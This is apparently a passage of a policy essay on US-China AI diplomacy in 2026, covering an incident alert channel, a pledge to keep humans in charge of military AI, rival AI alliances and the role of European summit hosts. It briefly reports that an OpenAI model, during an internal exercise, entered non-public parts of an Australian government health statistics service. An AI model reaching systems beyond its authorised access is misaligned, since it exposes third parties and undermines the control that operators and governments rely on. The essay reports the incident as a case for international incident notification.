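Nobody outside the two governments seems to know how the alert channel would work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant an alert, or what each side would tell the other. By 17 November neither government had published a threshold, named the officials who would staff the channel or explained what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

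The channel may not be open yet. In November, Bessent still described it as something the countries were setting up, and neither side is known to have used it.

An incident from June 2026 shows why the missing definition matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, officials in Beijing would have wanted to know within hours whether it was an accident or an American attack, and American officials would have had to decide whether a company's mistake was worth a call. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche thought the two countries still lacked shared criteria for notifying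 each other and a common idea of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Some commentators compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, and the comparison supports the channel more than it may seem to. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline (actually a teleprinter) in 1963, but they did not agree until 1971 to notify each other at once of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Governments can therefore open a channel before they agree on definitions. But a channel works only if the other side answers. When the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

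The dialogue could matter more than the channel. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary listed neither subject. Ministers in Seoul discussed similar testing in 2024, in the statement that China did not sign, but comparing methods is much less demanding than letting outsiders test your models. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought cooperation might begin with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could slow even those.

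### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduced the official Chinese account, in which Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

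The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and he called this one of the trip's main achievements (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account includes only Xi's general remark about human control, with no agreement on military AI. Bessent also applied the agreement to any military decision at one point and only to a "major military operation" at another. An automated system that shoots down small drones would violate the first version but not the second. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted a week later.

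Evidence of the dialogue's November round is also hard to find. Two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. The conversation in Shenzhen may have been meant to count as that round, or officials may have met without publicity.

On the same day, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had again restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Bessent saw no contradiction because he considered competition unrelated to keeping a human involved in major military operations.

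By the four measures, the bilateral route did very well on attendance, because both presidents came every time. Its record on signature is less clear, because the two sides issued parallel statements and only one has described an agreement on military AI. It produced a little content on AI risk, since an incident channel deals with things going wrong with powerful models, which neither the Paris declaration nor the New Delhi Declaration really addressed. There has been almost no visible follow-through so far.

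### Europe's part

The two governments prepared the September agreement in New York and announced it in Washington, and neither government's account mentions a European. A European could still have mediated quietly, as Norway did between Israel and the PLO in 1993. But Bessent and He were already talking regularly about tariffs, so it is difficult to see why they would have needed a go-between.

France may have had a weaker kind of influence through the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, which it hosted at Évian from 15 to 17 June. Brookings lists "incident sharing" among the AI subjects discussed there, and three months later the United States proposed an incident channel to China. American officials could have taken the idea from Évian, but could just as easily have taken it from the Cold War or the news.

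### Two clubs

While their presidents were getting along, each government was also gathering its own friends.

China's project is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to build up their own AI and innovate together. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. At a discussion among officials and experts that Brookings helped organise that month, speakers were unimpressed by the organisation, which they said had no Western members and few African ones. One called it an exercise in optics. They also thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

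The American equivalent is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The EU joined at the initiative's second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June, along with Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and six other countries, bringing the total to 24. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Pax Silica also has little substance so far. Its declaration is non-binding, and the first funding round offers three grants of between $1 million and $50 million, starting with a pilot scheme to speed up shipments through Panama's ports.

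In Paris, Macron's envoy had talked of a "third way" between the Americans and the Chinese. Sixteen months later, the EU had joined an American-led group on chip supply chains. So had the Netherlands, whose export licences were Europe's best source of leverage over Beijing. Beijing could reasonably question whether an EU host was still independent, which is a problem for anyone who hopes Europe will convene the two powers.

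Europe had not simply chosen a side. Brookings reported that many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models after the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. They may have joined because they depended on the United States and were nervous about it. Tisné gave the same reason for wanting a third group. China was also still willing to sign a text alongside Pax Silica countries, as it had in New Delhi the day after India joined Pax Silica.

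Speakers at the Brookings discussion worried that the two clubs would make everyone see AI governance as a choice between two camps. If that happens, the few meetings that both the United States and China attend become more valuable.

### Where both powers still sat

The largest of those meetings was the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Paris signatories had promised to help start. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and according to Brookings it was the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The United States was therefore taking part at working level in a process that Kratsios had attacked in New Delhi five months before. China is much keener on the UN. When a reporter asked in September whether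 the new dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI globally, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

Both countries also belong to the G20, a group of large economies, whose innovation ministers issued a statement in September. The United States held the G20 presidency that year, so China took part in another forum without needing a European invitation.

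At Évian, France reversed its Paris approach. It brought AI company heads and other executives to the leaders' lunch, representing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and the French company Mistral. It also involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partner countries, but China was not there. The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, including one that called for age-appropriate AI systems for children and joint action against AI-generated images of child abuse.

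A G7 host is not obliged to invite China, and including the companies is useful because they know the most about their own models. But the G7 summit only confirms that France is good at gathering Western governments and developers, and it adds no evidence that France can bring the United States and China together.

### The case that Europe is unnecessary

Washington and Beijing made more progress on AI incidents in one week of September 2026 than they had in four AI summits. Trump was publicly rejecting global rules at the time, which suggests that he objects to multilateral texts much more than to dealing with Xi. If that is right, adding a host and dozens of other signatories makes an American agreement with China less likely.

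The subject also suits talks between two parties better than talks among fifty. A useful alert would reveal that a government or one of its companies had lost control of something, and might include details that an enemy could exploit. Washington and Beijing might tell each other that in confidence, but neither would want to tell a whole conference.

The two presidents can also trade favours that no European leader could offer. In the same months they discussed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, American coal and farm exports, and Taiwan. A small concession on AI is easier to make as part of such a package. Leicht's objection in New Delhi, that nothing was forcing the two countries to coordinate, may no longer hold. Stronger models may have done more to bring the two sides together than any host could. ChinaTechNews noted that the September deal followed weeks of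 calls from technology and political figures for stricter AI rules.

This case depends heavily on the deal being worth something. Two short paragraphs and an undefined channel are a modest achievement, and a sceptic could say that the United States and China have proved only that they can produce vague statements without European help. Dealing directly with each other, the two governments also avoided the difficult subjects. Neither is known to have offered to limit its own frontier models, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

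### What a European host could still add

The clearest gap in a bilateral deal is that it leaves out every other country. In June an OpenAI model got into an Australian government system, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not warn Canberra. Other countries will also have to live with whatever the two powers decide is an acceptable risk. They can refuse to buy models or to share data about incidents on their own territory, so an agreement they had helped write would probably work better. Someone has to bring them in, and the UN is the obvious candidate, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more meeting of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and speakers at the Brookings discussion found its first session rather abstract.

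Europe could also contribute scientific assessment. Brookings reported that at the UN meeting in Geneva, the European Commission's Roberto Viola asked for a baseline of trustworthy, independent science and cautioned against a "race to the bottom". This is the clearest recent example of a European government or institution asking for something that Washington and Beijing had not already arranged between themselves. If American and Chinese officials ever try to define a serious incident, each side will suspect the other of using tests that favour its own companies, so a neutral account of what models can do would help.

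The UN's scientific panel presented its first report at the same meeting. It estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. It also found that the length of software task that AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The panel, chaired by Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, has 40 members from every region and a three-year remit. Europe can give it money and experts, as it could any UN body, but the panel does not need a European summit to do its work. The better argument for a European host is historical, since such assessments began with the International AI Safety Report, which came out of the summit at Bletchley Park.

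The most persuasive reason to keep a summit going seems to be continuity, because relations between the United States and China break down regularly and AI talks could easily break down with them. China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and it suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. Guo has described the AI dialogue as "integral" to a stable relationship, which implies that a worse relationship could end it. The present warmth is also quite personal. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 unless they extend it again.

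By contrast, the United States and China have attended all four AI summits, including the one in Paris, when they were on much worse terms. A regular meeting gives officials a reason to be in the same city even when neither government wants to request talks. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen happened alongside a summit of 21 economies, and American and Soviet diplomats signed the 1963 hotline agreement in Geneva, where both countries were attending a disarmament conference.

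The summits and talks do not have to take place in Europe. India kept the summit series going, and Shenzhen is another venue outside Europe. Europe's advantage is that several of its governments want to host and are willing to pay for it. After 2026, it is hard to argue that the United States and China need a European broker to start talking about AI. They might still benefit from a European host that brings in other countries or keeps a meeting scheduled for when their own talks stop.

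### Geneva and Manchester

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its contribution should be measured against the arrangements the United States and China already have. If both sign a Geneva text that merely welcomes their own incident channel, Switzerland will have added little. If they agree to something new there, such as a common definition of a serious AI incident or a promise to warn other affected countries as well as each other, that would be evidence that a European host helps. The evidence would be stronger if their bilateral talks had lapsed by then and officials used the summit to restart them.

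The case for a European host would be weaker if the United States or China refused to sign, especially if the two kept dealing with each other directly. It would also be weaker if both sent junior delegations. The UN's second Global Dialogue takes place only a month earlier, which could make it hard to tell who deserves credit for any progress.

Britain's plan is more ambitious. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and said that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks on AI systems, and beneficial uses. Britain is outside the EU, so a success would be better evidence about European hosts in general than about the EU.

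The better test of Britain's G20 summit is whether the United States and China accept disclosure and independent checks. China stayed out of the Seoul ministers' statement, which supported outside evaluations, and Trump opposes anything that looks like global regulation. Attendance would prove little, because both countries are G20 members and would normally come anyway. A sentence about human control would not prove much either, since Xi has said he wants it and Bessent says that Trump has agreed to a military version. If both governments accepted even a voluntary duty to report serious incidents to the rest of the G20, a European host would have obtained something that neither the Paris summit nor the bilateral talks produced. If Britain had to drop disclosure and independent checks to get both signatures, it would have repeated the outcome in New Delhi. If it kept them and one of the two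 countries refused to sign, that would be evidence against Britain's ability to convene them on AI risk, though the same text might have failed under any host.
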